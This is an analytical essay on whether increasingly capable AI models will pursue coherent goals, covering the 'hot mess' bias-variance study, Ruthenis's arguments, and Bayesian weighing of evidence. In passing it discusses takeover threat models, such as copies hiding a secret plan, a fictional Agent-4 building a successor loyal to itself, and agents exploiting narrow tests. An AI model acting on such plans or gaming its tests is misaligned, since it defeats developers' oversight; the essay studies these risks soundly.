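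An answer in the discussion of *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* suggested that systems that learn may have a range of possible goals instead of one fixed goal, and that this range depends heavily on the situation and shifts as they encounter new ones. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports a trend that would fit this. The characters of AI assistants feel less coherent than they used to, even as the models become more capable. Nostalgebraist presents this as a subjective impression, and a chatbot's manner may be a poor guide to what it does in a long task.

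The idea of personas comes from how pretraining works. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, a model has to predict what each of them would do, which depends on what they believe and want. Anthropic compares a pretrained model to an author who must understand the psychology of many characters. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, builds on this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He rejects what he calls the pessimists' hidden assumption that models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He argues that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining, and that later training seems mainly to select among these personas. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so its methods don't have to be derived solely from the goal.

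Amodei is only partly optimistic on this question, since he also writes that models' long-term coherence increases with capability because longer tasks need it. The persona view also leaves room for more unity than it might seem to, because if later training selects one persona, that persona will appear in run after run. A model that was honest everywhere would have a mild common aim, and so would one that was suspicious of people everywhere, even if it had no plan.

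### The rarity of optimisers

Hägele and colleagues give a more mathematical reason to expect incoherence. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes according to a rule, such as a pendulum or the weather. A language model generating text is one too, because each fragment it adds affects what it adds next. An optimiser of a fixed loss is a dynamical system whose changes keep reducing one quantity, the loss. They argue that such optimisers have "measure zero" among dynamical systems, which means, roughly, that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. They conclude that we shouldn't expect AI systems to act as optimisers unless considerable effort goes into making them do so, and that this gets harder as models gain abilities and have more possible states and actions.

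A toy case shows where the zero comes from. Let the state consist of two numbers, *x* and *y*, which change at these rates:

rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *by*

rate of change of *y* = *cx* + *dy*

The system moves straight downhill on some fixed loss, at a speed that matches the slope, only if *b* exactly equals *c*. If we pick the four numbers at random, the chance of that is zero. A looser test requires only that the system always move closer to the target *x* = *y* = 0, wherever it starts. If we draw the numbers independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 15% of systems pass this test. With three numbers in the state instead of two, about 2.5% pass, and the share keeps falling steeply as the state grows. So the chance is exactly zero only under the strict definition, but even systems that pass the looser test are very rare among random systems as large as a language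 model.

The critique of the "hot mess" paper treats this argument as so weak that it leaves the refutation to a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's reply was that almost every interesting property has measure zero, including the ability to produce grammatical English. By the same reasoning, we should expect language models to be unable to write a sentence. Developers find systems through a training process that pushes hard towards useful behaviour, so the rarity of such behaviour among all possible systems is little evidence of where that process ends up.

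Optimists have made the same objection. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that developers can control AI unusually well because they can adjust every weight. In 2024 they criticised a counting argument made by some pessimists, that a trained AI would probably have a deceptive goal because far more possible goals would lead it to deceive its developers than to serve them honestly. Belrose and Pope replied that a similar count would wrongly imply that neural networks never learn anything general, because most networks that fit their training data would fail on everything else. Anyone who accepts this reply can hardly argue that AI systems won't be optimisers because optimisers are rare.

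Sohl-Dickstein argued more modestly that nearly all interesting properties take hard work to obtain, and that AI companies work hard to reduce their systems' overall error but make no serious effort to change how that error divides between consistent mistakes and variation. If a system's error falls from 40 points to 4, and variation accounts for half of it both times, the system has become far more reliable, but its remaining mistakes are as erratic as before. This seems right, and it is a reason not to expect training to make every remaining failure consistent. But the argument applies only to those failures. Losing track of a task raises the overall error, so companies are already training against it, and Sohl-Dickstein also expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes that training rewards.

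### Coordination between conflicting drives

Pessimists have a reason to think that a messy mind would tidy itself up. One participant in the discussion of 1a3orn's argument imagined two ferrets operating a robot. One ferret wants bagels and the other wants to argue on an internet forum. If they fight for the controls, the first might sell the robot's phone for ten dollars to buy three bagels, and the second might drop a box of a hundred bagels for five minutes of arguing. Both would get more of what they want if they cooperated. They might, for example, agree to make the robot maximise

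min(*c*<sub>1</sub> × bagels, *c*<sub>2</sub> × time on the forum)

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are numbers that set the terms of the deal. The formula counts only whichever ferret is doing worse, so the robot always helps that one next. From then on it behaves like a single agent with a single, slightly odd goal.

The same participant gave the example of reading social media in bed at midnight, which seemed stupid during the day but never at the time. The solution was to leave the phone outside the bedroom. This is another way for conflict between drives to end, with the far-sighted drive controlling the short-sighted one without any agreement between them.

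But the ferrets can cooperate only because they share one robot, can see the harm their fighting does, and have some way of keeping a bargain. A language model's habits don't interact when they are active in different runs. The run that fixed the calendar and the run that put the fault back had opposite goals, yet neither did worse for it, because each did what its own customer wanted. Habits that clash within a run do make it less effective, and training will tend to remove them if this lowers the score. The argument therefore supports coherence within a run much more strongly than it supports a shared aim across all runs.

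Coordination also takes effort that a system could spend on other things. In the discussion of the critique, one participant imagined an agent that is less coherent than its rival but so much more intelligent that it can still permanently disempower the rival. The agent could become more coherent first, but it doesn't need to. The same participant thought an agent with unlimited ambitions would do better to become more coherent early, as a kind of investment. But assuming that an agent has unlimited ambitions is close to assuming the single ambitious goal that the argument was meant to establish.

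### Persistence by design

Some pessimists point out that developers are building persistence into agents on purpose, so their argument doesn't depend on coherence emerging by itself. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects future agents to keep forgetting what they are doing. But customers pay for agents that follow the current instructions, and a goal carried over from the last customer's job would only get in the way.

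One of these pessimists also raised the possibility that a highly intelligent system could conclude, without becoming coherent, that its goals differ from what it or its developers had supposed. Such a system will probably think about what its goals are, since getting them wrong would waste a lot of its work. Whether the conclusion would have any effect depends partly on whether it persists beyond the run in which the system reached it.

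### Memory across runs

The calendar example assumed that each run starts afresh. If the model could keep its notes, one run might record that the tests check only a few time zones, and the next might exploit that. An aim nobody asked for could enter the notes during one job and still be there for the next. Over time, the notes could give the system the lasting goal that the optimists say its weights don't contain.

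A stronger version of memory is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. 1a3orn sees no real need to join separate contexts together and thinks developers are fairly unlikely to do so. An opponent replied that AI companies are openly working on continual learning and are almost certainly within five years of something that functions like it. 1a3orn conceded that being wrong about this would justify at least a little more pessimism, but added that an agent running for many times longer than any run in its training might start behaving strangely or stop functioning.

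This is probably the weakest point in the optimists' case, because it depends on how companies choose to build their products, and customers like an assistant that remembers them. But if the assistant keeps notes in plain English, people can read them, delete them or keep them from passing between customers. Lessons stored in the weights would be much harder to inspect.

### Dangers without a single goal

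If the optimists are right, this most weakens the scenario in which a model forms a secret plan, behaves well in every test and has all its copies wait for the right moment, because copies that don't share a goal would have no such plan to hide.

Other dangers don't require an AI to pursue a single goal. A reviewer of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay imagined giving the US Congress the power to do almost anything it wanted. The essay's survey had ranked Congress among the least coherent organisations, but it would still pursue money and influence effectively, because these help with almost any goal, including goals that contradict each other. Large companies also seek power without being very coherent, and people mostly tolerate them. Other companies, governments and the public are strong enough to restrain them, but might not be strong enough to restrain a far more capable AI. Sohl-Dickstein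 doubts the usual story of AI risk, but has called losing control of a collection of hot messes worryingly plausible.

A system that switches goals can do a lot of damage before it switches. One of 1a3orn's critics said it would be reassuring to know that an AI would get distracted before taking over the world, but couldn't see how anyone would know that. Amodei similarly worries that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be focused and persistent, and some will be destructive. He imagines one model that was trained on many stories about machines rebelling and comes to expect itself to rebel, and another that concludes it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. Neither needs to want power for its own sake. Since Amodei expects millions of copies to run at once, even a rare behaviour could appear many times.

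Training can also instil the wrong goal quite openly. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's consistent error, or bias, into two parts:

bias = bias<sub>mesa</sub> + bias<sub>spec</sub>

A model's average behaviour can differ from what its developers intended in two ways. The behaviour can depart from the training objective, and the objective can depart from the developers' intent. Hägele and colleagues worry that, where developers have specified the objective badly, better models will eliminate the first gap and the variation between tries, leaving mostly the second. For example, if a developer rewards a calendar agent for passing tests, a more capable agent will pass them more dependably, whether or not the meetings appear at the right time. This problem becomes more prominent as capability grows, and it can arise even if the model has no hidden goal.

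If the prompt determines what a system pursues, people can also give it bad goals, such as a terrorist's. Amodei likens powerful AI to a country of geniuses, and an obedient version of it to a country of mercenaries.

Finally, an incoherent system might build a coherent one. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, a system called Agent-4 has many conflicting heuristics, much as people do, and can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It can put off most of these questions and still design a successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

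## When do today's models tell us anything about later ones?

Optimists and pessimists agree about much of what today's models do, but disagree about whether any of it carries over to later systems. Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, took about the most extreme position available. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the full range of human mental abilities. If Ruthenis is right, we learn almost nothing about an AGI's coherence from watching a language model lose track of its work.

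### One limit on ability and danger

Ruthenis, a pessimist, accepts nearly everything optimists say about present models. Optimists say these models respond to situations with learned habits and contain no hidden planner working out how to fool the developers. Ruthenis agrees, and adds that a company could make such a model a thousand times larger, using the same training methods, without ending the world.

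But Ruthenis takes this as a sign that language models aren't on the way to AGI. The old arguments about AI risk concerned systems that understand the world as people do and plan to change it, but have more processing power and different values. The only known systems of roughly this kind are people and some groups of people. Ruthenis writes that studying gorilla brains won't help you win a debate about moral philosophy against a human, even though gorillas are impressive animals too.

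On this view, current models are safe because they can't search through possible actions for ones that serve their goals. This limit keeps them from plotting against anyone, but it also keeps them from founding a new science. AI companies want systems that can found new sciences, so they will look for a way to remove the limit, and doing so will also remove the safety it provides.

Ruthenis worries that nobody will notice when this happens. A researcher might correctly conclude that current models are safe and go back to making them more capable. Years later, the researcher might find a small design change that fixes an annoying weakness. The new system would still look like a language model with a minor tweak, so the researcher would go on believing that it is safe, even though the change removed the property that made the earlier models safe.

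The argument also limits what pessimists can infer from current models. If these models are too unlike an AGI for their good behaviour to reassure us, their bad behaviour shouldn't alarm us much about AGI either.

Ruthenis puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks language models can become AGI. This may be a sensible rule for deciding what companies are allowed to build, since a mistake could be irreversible, but it isn't evidence about how likely language models are to become AGI.

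### The mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis also predicted that language models would not do "anything really interesting", and in particular would not invent whole new fields on their own or make discoveries that revolutionised technology.

In August 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced in at least ten years. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, puts the cost at under $2,000 per problem. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge then worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*,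 describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the last great open problem of geometric topology.

Like Ruthenis, forecasters with strong records did not expect this. Williams notes that they had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

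The prediction that language models would do nothing really interesting has failed. The narrower prediction, that they would not invent whole fields alone, is harder to judge. *The month AI conquered math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying in August that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics. One of the two proofs of the Poincaré result follows a programme that human mathematicians, including Morrison, had already developed (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either.

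The failure shows that Ruthenis put the limit on language models' abilities in the wrong place, but not whether ability and danger share a limit. They might share one that is still some way off, if great mathematics takes less planning than Ruthenis assumed. Or the newest systems may have already passed it, in which case they should be able to plot. But if these systems can do everything Ruthenis thought required a planner and still have no aims beyond their tasks, the claim of a shared limit is wrong. A theorem can't settle which of these is true, because its proof is equally valid whatever the system's aims were.

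The failure does undermine the advice to ignore present models. Ruthenis set them aside because they were so far from the systems that pessimists worry about. That reason gets weaker each time a model does something that was supposed to be beyond it.

*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an October 2025 post apparently also by Ruthenis, had already made an exception for mathematics. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once and can learn only so much in a lifetime, so they need to invent new concepts to complete a hard proof. A model can hold far more at once and may recall an obscure theorem that solves the problem. A computer can also check its attempts and discard the bad ones. Language models might therefore automate formal mathematics without inventing new concepts. The post gave about 80% probability to scenarios in which they never become AGI and are fairly disappointing even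 at improving themselves.

The exception predates the 2026 results, so it wasn't made up afterwards as an excuse. But if a system on the safe side of the line can prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can no longer use a great proof to determine which side a system is on, and we need another way to find out before it is too late.

The discarded attempts matter for coherence too. Willison points out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Those failures don't affect the ten proofs, but a system that loses track of the task in most of its runs, and succeeds because a checker rejects its mistakes, needs much less persistence of its own than one that stays on task.

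Williams gives two ways to read the Riemann result. One is Yudkowsky's, who called it the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" that people had named in advance. The other is that the ability may not reach far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model that can solve the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp rise in the discovery of software security flaws, and for the widely used programs cURL and OpenSSL, AI is credited in most of the extra reports. This extends the pattern beyond mathematics, but not very far, since people can usually test whether a security flaw is real. We would learn more about whether a system can hold on to a standard of its own from tasks that have no such test, such as planning a wedding.

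### Replies to Ruthenis

Critics said that Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* divided AGI too sharply from everything else. A later reviewer agreed that a fact about one thing called "AI" needn't hold for another, but pointed out that it isn't clear what counts as a language model, or whether a model still counts after reinforcement learning on its written reasoning. The reviewer also doubted that predicting text rules out having goals, because a system that predicts what people will decide may come to make decisions in a similar way. And current models do well at so many tasks with such simple methods that they have probably captured some of what makes human thinking general.

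This objection has since grown stronger. Ruthenis allowed that a model with a scaffold and a few changes might no longer be a "mere" language model, and the leading systems of 2026 have scaffolds and a great deal of reinforcement learning. A defender of Ruthenis can consistently say that these systems have therefore left the safe class. But then their behaviour is evidence about the dangerous class, and the defender can't also dismiss it by saying that the systems are too different from an AGI to teach us anything.

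Another critic asked how much goal-seeking a system needs at each level of ability. To get a chimpanzee to work, you usually have to offer it something it wants, such as food. Language models turned out to be useful without this kind of motivation. They could instead have summarised novels because they craved novels, and used what they knew of persuasion to get more of them from their users. The critic imagined people who fear an alien invasion capturing an animal from the aliens' planet. The animal is as clever as a chimpanzee, and they find that it happily follows instructions. This would be some comfort, though it would not prove that the aliens were friendly.

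Ruthenis thought it would be almost no comfort, and replied with a different story. A tribe adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced city, and the puppy grows up loyal. The tribe would be foolish to conclude from this that the city's rulers aren't about to kill them for their land. The critic answered that language models, unlike puppies, can do valuable intellectual work, and that the comfort came from people being able to steer the models and having found no hidden drives in them, rather than from the models being nice.

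I think of these two stories as differing mainly in how closely the animal resembles what people fear.

Evidence about one system is informative about another when the same causes produce the result in both. One critic gives the example of an engineer who can study a spring with an electrical circuit because similar equations govern both. Calling two systems "AI" doesn't establish that they are alike in this way. If developers train later systems in much the same way as present ones, we can learn from what the training does now, but we can learn much less if they switch to a new method or let systems keep learning after release.

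The same test applies to Ruthenis's own comparison with people. People plot and fight over small differences in values, but they also tend to care about each other and have not destroyed the world. To know which of these facts carry over to AI, we would need to know what causes each one and whether training reproduces that cause.

Several critics accepted that the ordinary good behaviour of chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems, but thought careful experiments could provide stronger evidence. For example, researchers can give a small model a suspected fault and study how it arises. Ruthenis conceded that the title might be overstated, and that current models provide some evidence about how training shapes a system.

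*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment aimed at predicting what later models can do. It uses small, automatically generated tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability, which may underlie success at long tasks. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 (1 is a perfect linear relationship) with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The result is preliminary, and almost any two abilities will rise together if newer models are better at everything. These tests also measure what models can do, and we would need different ones to learn what they aim at.

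The reviewer also argued that the theories that predict catastrophe from advanced AI predict roughly the good behaviour we see now. They predict catastrophe for systems that have goals too complex to specify exactly, face decisions nobody can rehearse in a simulation, and are capable enough to make a catastrophic mistake. The reviewer thought no existing system met these conditions. If so, pessimists should have expected the lack of catastrophe so far.

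### Weighing an observation

An observation favours one view over another to the degree that the first view made it more likely. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, puts this as

odds after = odds before × *P*(observation if pessimists are right) / *P*(observation if optimists are right)

where the odds are the probability that the pessimists are right divided by the probability that the optimists are. For simplicity, suppose that one side or the other must be right, and that they disagree about whether systems capable of long, hard tasks will have a common aim across contexts. All the numbers below are illustrative.

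Weak models are incoherent, but this hardly helps us choose between optimists and pessimists, because both expected it. Pessimists expected it because they think coherence comes with competence. If we start from even odds, and optimists gave this incoherence a probability of 0.95 while pessimists gave it 0.90, the odds in favor of the pessimists fall from 1 to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The probability that the pessimists are right therefore falls only from 50% to 49%.

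Suppose that models start to finish week-long tasks, and careful tests find no common aim in them. Optimists gave this outcome a probability of 0.80. Pessimists thought that such tasks would require a common aim, so they gave it only 0.30. Multiplying the odds that the pessimists are right by 0.30/0.80 lowers the probability of their view to 26%.

Pessimists might instead have placed the threshold well above week-long tasks and given the absence of a common aim a probability of 0.75. Their confidence would then have fallen only from 49% to about 47%. But it would also have risen less if the tests had found a common aim, to 54% rather than the 77% reached by pessimists who gave its absence 0.30.

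A high threshold is fair if people set it before anyone can know how the models will turn out, as Ruthenis did in 2023. If people raise it after each disappointment, no observation ever counts. For this reason, one of Soares's critics asked for predictions in advance, and predicted that AIs would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without a general tendency to pursue goals across situations.

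Evidence can also change which pessimists are more likely to be right. Suppose we begin with 50% on the optimists, 25% on pessimists who expect a common aim by the time models finish week-long tasks, and 25% on pessimists who expect it later. If the tests find no common aim, the same probabilities give 60% to the optimists, 11% to the first group of pessimists and 28% to the second, so most of the remaining worry is about systems that don't exist yet.

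Today's models come from a few companies that use similar methods. Once we know that one of them is incoherent, we should expect the others to be, whichever side is right. If we multiplied the odds by 0.90/0.95 for each of twenty incoherent models, we would put the pessimists at 25%, but we would be counting the same evidence many times.

The critic who compared models with chimpanzees estimated that the evidence supports, by a factor of 1.5 to 2, the hope that AI could greatly speed up new science without dangerous goal-seeking. That would move someone from even odds to between 60% and 67%. The critic thought people should make such small revisions continually, and larger ones as systems get closer to AGI. That seems better than waiting for an AGI to appear before learning anything.

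### Level and trend

The level of incoherence is how much there is at a given moment, and its trend is how that amount changes as models become more competent. The two can have quite different implications for the same view.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares calls the gap between language models and systems that want things quantitative, and says it is shrinking. Models in 2023 were bad at long tasks, so their low level of wanting was consistent with Soares's view. In the discussion below the essay, one of Soares's defenders thought that prompted models in a suitable scaffold already wanted things to some degree. If wanting comes in degrees and rises with success at long tasks, we can test the claim before AGI arrives. Models that get much better at long tasks without returning to their targets any more reliably would count against Soares, whatever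 level of wanting they started from.

A trend is weaker evidence about Ruthenis's view. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes a possible sudden "awakening", in which a model's inner workings change and a whole class of strange failures disappears at once. Someone who expects such a jump need not be surprised if the trend stays flat for years. A flat trend shows that the jump hasn't happened yet, but it can't rule out a later one.

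Trends are also easy to mismeasure, because the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. Suppose an old model loses track of 40% of hour-long tasks. Its successor loses track of only 10% of those, but of 40% of day-long tasks. Testers who give each model tasks at the edge of its ability will find 40% both times and report no improvement. If they instead give both models hour-long tasks, they will see the rate fall to 10%, but may miss that the new model still often loses track of the longer tasks people now give it. A useful study has to vary the model and the difficulty of the task separately.

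Pessimists and optimists both expect more competent models to be more persistent within a task, so a rise in this kind of coherence supports Soares's first claim but isn't evidence for one side over the other. A rise in aims that nobody asked for, appearing in unrelated tasks, would be such evidence.

### Signs of growing coherence

The same standard applies when models become more coherent. Suppose models start finishing tasks that take a day instead of an hour. If pessimists had given this a 95% chance and optimists 90%, someone who thought the two views equally likely would now give the pessimists' view about 51%. A pessimist who claims that this vindicates the theory is making too much of weak evidence, as is an optimist who claims that a confused chatbot refutes it.

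Even an aim that a model pursues across contexts may not support the pessimists' view. Developers train models to be honest in every context, so both sides should expect some honesty in every context. An aim is stronger evidence if nobody trained the model towards it, and if it persists when the prompt doesn't hint at it and gives the model some reason to act otherwise.

A striking anecdote can be weak evidence if it was found by searching many runs. Suppose one side expects a model to pursue some odd aim of its own in 1 run out of 1,000, and the other side expects 1 in 2,000. Anyone who searches 10,000 runs is more than 99% likely to find at least one example whichever side is right, so finding one does little to show which side that is. The number of examples is more useful, because finding ten would be about seven times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

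### Predictions

Pessimists and optimists each differ among themselves, and pessimists who expect a sudden change would make their predictions only for systems beyond the threshold. The two sides expect roughly the following as competence rises.

| | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of errors | Remaining errors increasingly look like steady pursuit of a wrong target | Many remaining errors still vary from one try to the next, especially on hard tasks |
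| Task length | Longer tasks bring stronger persistence, eventually towards targets that prompts don't control | Longer tasks bring stronger persistence, but the target still comes from the prompt |
| Stability across contexts | The same unrequested aims appear in unrelated tasks | Aims change with the prompt, though traits such as honesty may last |
| Effects of training | Training on varied tasks strengthens a general aim, such as reward-seeking | Training adds context-bound heuristics and makes models better at following instructions |

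## Do errors become less consistent as models grow and tasks get harder?

Pessimists expect that as models become more competent, their remaining errors will look more like steady pursuit of a wrong target. In the 2023 "hot mess" essay, Sohl-Dickstein predicted instead that errors would become less consistent as systems got smarter. He first tested this by surveying scientists, and later helped Hägele and colleagues test it on language models.

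### The 2023 survey

Fourteen scientists took part, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them made a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them the hypothesis.

The more intelligent one group thought an entity was, the less coherent the other group tended to think it was. This was true among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. The scientists judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

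The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question had three parts: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. One commenter argued that the first two parts suggest an entity that wants one specific thing, so a thermostat would rate as more coherent than Google. The third part is about whether an entity's efforts work against each other. Someone who skilfully pursues five unrelated hobbies does badly only on the first two parts, while someone who keeps making and abandoning the same New Year's resolution does badly on the third. None of the three parts covers whether an entity would do the same thing if it faced the same situation again.

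Another reader objected to the list of organisations. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being well run, so among famous organisations the badly run ones will tend to be clever, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that people may also see incoherence when they don't understand what a clever creature is doing. We can learn something from the survey about how scientists use the word "coherent", but very little about AI.

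### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a measurement. A watch that always runs ten minutes fast has a large bias and no variance. A watch that is ten minutes fast on some days and ten minutes slow on others has no bias, since its errors cancel out, but a large variance. For a model that answers the same question many times,

error = bias² + variance

and, adding up over all the questions,

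error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The result ranges from 0, if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, to 1, if its errors come entirely from variation between tries. Because it is a share of the total error, it can rise while the total error falls.

In the summer of 2025, the study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. All are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also tried to fix software in SWE-bench, in runs limited to an hour or 250 messages, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

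Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. In a check with 100 attempts, the averages over all questions stabilized after about 30, though the figures for single questions could still change. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts were split into three tries with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the measured variation there comes from changes to the prompt rather than from repeating the same one.

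### A single unit test

The measure has an odd property that is easiest to see with a unit test, which a program passes or fails. Hägele and colleagues don't give the calculation below, but it follows directly from their formula for programming tasks.

Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the target is always 1. If a model passes with probability *p*, its average score is *p*, and

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

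variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

error = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

On a single test, error-incoherence is just the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 99% |

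A model that improves from passing one time in ten to passing nine times in ten therefore becomes much less coherent by this measure, although most people would say that it had become more dependable. (At a pass rate of 100% there is no error left to divide up.)

Error-incoherence over many tests is the average pass rate, weighted by how often the model fails each test. It can rise or fall as a model improves. Suppose a model passes one test 80% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.25/1.1, or about 23%. If the model learns to pass the first test every time, that test drops out of the average and error-incoherence falls to 10%.

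Multiple-choice questions give more information, because a model can be wrong in several ways. Hägele and colleagues' main formula for these questions is more complicated, but they found similar patterns with a simpler one based on squared differences between probabilities. For example, suppose a question has four options and a model puts all its probability on one of them each time it answers. If the model is right half the time, its incoherence score under the simpler formula is 50% when its wrong answers are all the same and 67% when they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If it is right 90% of the time, the two scores are 90% and 93%. So the score depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other, but only slightly when the model is usually right.

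### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model, on average, wrote more reasoning or took more actions. This was true of all the models and kinds of task. Error-incoherence rose most steeply for o3-mini on the programming tasks. On GPQA, small and large versions of Qwen3 had nearly the same error-incoherence at each reasoning length, even though the large ones gave more correct answers.

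More mistakes don't necessarily mean more variance. A model that always makes the same wrong guess has an error-incoherence of zero, however hard the question. So the finding doesn't follow trivially from harder tasks leading to more mistakes, although one commenter thought it did.

The unit-test calculation doesn't explain the finding either. On a single test, a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence, yet the measure rose on questions that took more reasoning, where models did worse. The failures must also have been spread differently across questions. For example, a model that always passes 90 short tests and always fails another 10 has an error-incoherence of zero. If it passes each of 100 long tests half the time, its error-incoherence is 50%. The measured rise suggests that more of the failures on longer problems were on questions the model sometimes got right, which is a real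 result about consistency across repeats.

Longer questions are usually also harder, so it isn't clear whether length or difficulty matters. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts into those longer and those shorter than the median. Both groups did about equally well, but error-incoherence was substantially higher among the longer attempts. The unit-test calculation can't explain this either, because error-incoherence would be the same in both groups if every test had the same pass rate in both.

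A critic pointed out that this comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent. Some questions may have one tempting wrong answer that takes a line or two to justify, and several others that take a page. Short attempts would then tend to agree and long ones would not, because of the question rather than the model. Another possible explanation for the programming runs is that an agent that makes an unlucky early choice needs more actions to deal with the consequences, so a run may be long because something went wrong.

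The study's results with different reasoning budgets help test these explanations. A reasoning budget is a user setting for roughly how much a model thinks before answering. If length itself caused inconsistency, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. Instead, they slightly lowered it for every model except Sonnet 4, and they improved the answers. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at going back and correcting themselves, although the companies don't publish how the budgets work. Long attempts therefore seem to be more a sign of trouble than a cause of it.

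### Larger models

The results on size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how much reasoning the largest Qwen3 model wrote, and ran smaller versions on the same groups. Larger models did better in every group, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Results were similar on GPQA and in most of the tests on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

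The calculation for unit tests could explain this pattern, even though the formula for multiple-choice questions is different. On the hardest questions, small models are nearly always wrong and larger ones are sometimes right, which raises error-incoherence. On easy questions, larger models always get right most of what small models nearly always get right, and their remaining errors come from a handful of questions that they get wrong every time. This lowers error-incoherence. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which the analysis assumes is correct. Growing ability could therefore produce both trends without any change in whether a model's mistakes serve a goal.

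Hägele and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to imitate an optimiser, which works like a ball rolling down the side of a long, narrow valley towards its lowest point. An ordinary program computed 20,000 such paths, using four numbers to describe each position, and the models learned to predict the next step. Each model then generated its own paths from thousands of starting points. Larger models followed the correct path for longer, and bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

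The models in this experiment always chose the most probable next digit, so a second attempt from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The variance must have come from differences between starting points, and the experiment therefore doesn't show how much repeated attempts vary. The largest of these models also had only 5 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than the largest Qwen3.

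*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the critic RobertM, objects that error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in most of the experiments. Gemma 3's fell on four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the fifth. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how we weigh the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear rise with intelligence. But those two were the 2023 survey and the valley experiment. The setting with mixed results was the one that used real language models of different sizes. Sohl-Dickstein's more modest claim, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors on a fixed task less incoherent, is better supported. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues likewise calls the relationship "inconsistent".

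Sohl-Dickstein also argues that errors will become less consistent because people will give smarter models longer tasks. This may well be true of the hardest tasks at any given time. Models could still become steadily more dependable on any particular task, as both pessimists and optimists expect.

### Averaging several answers

Averaging a model's answers is an easy way to remove some inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.10 and variance is 0.30, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten answers reduces variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to about 23%, without any change to the model.

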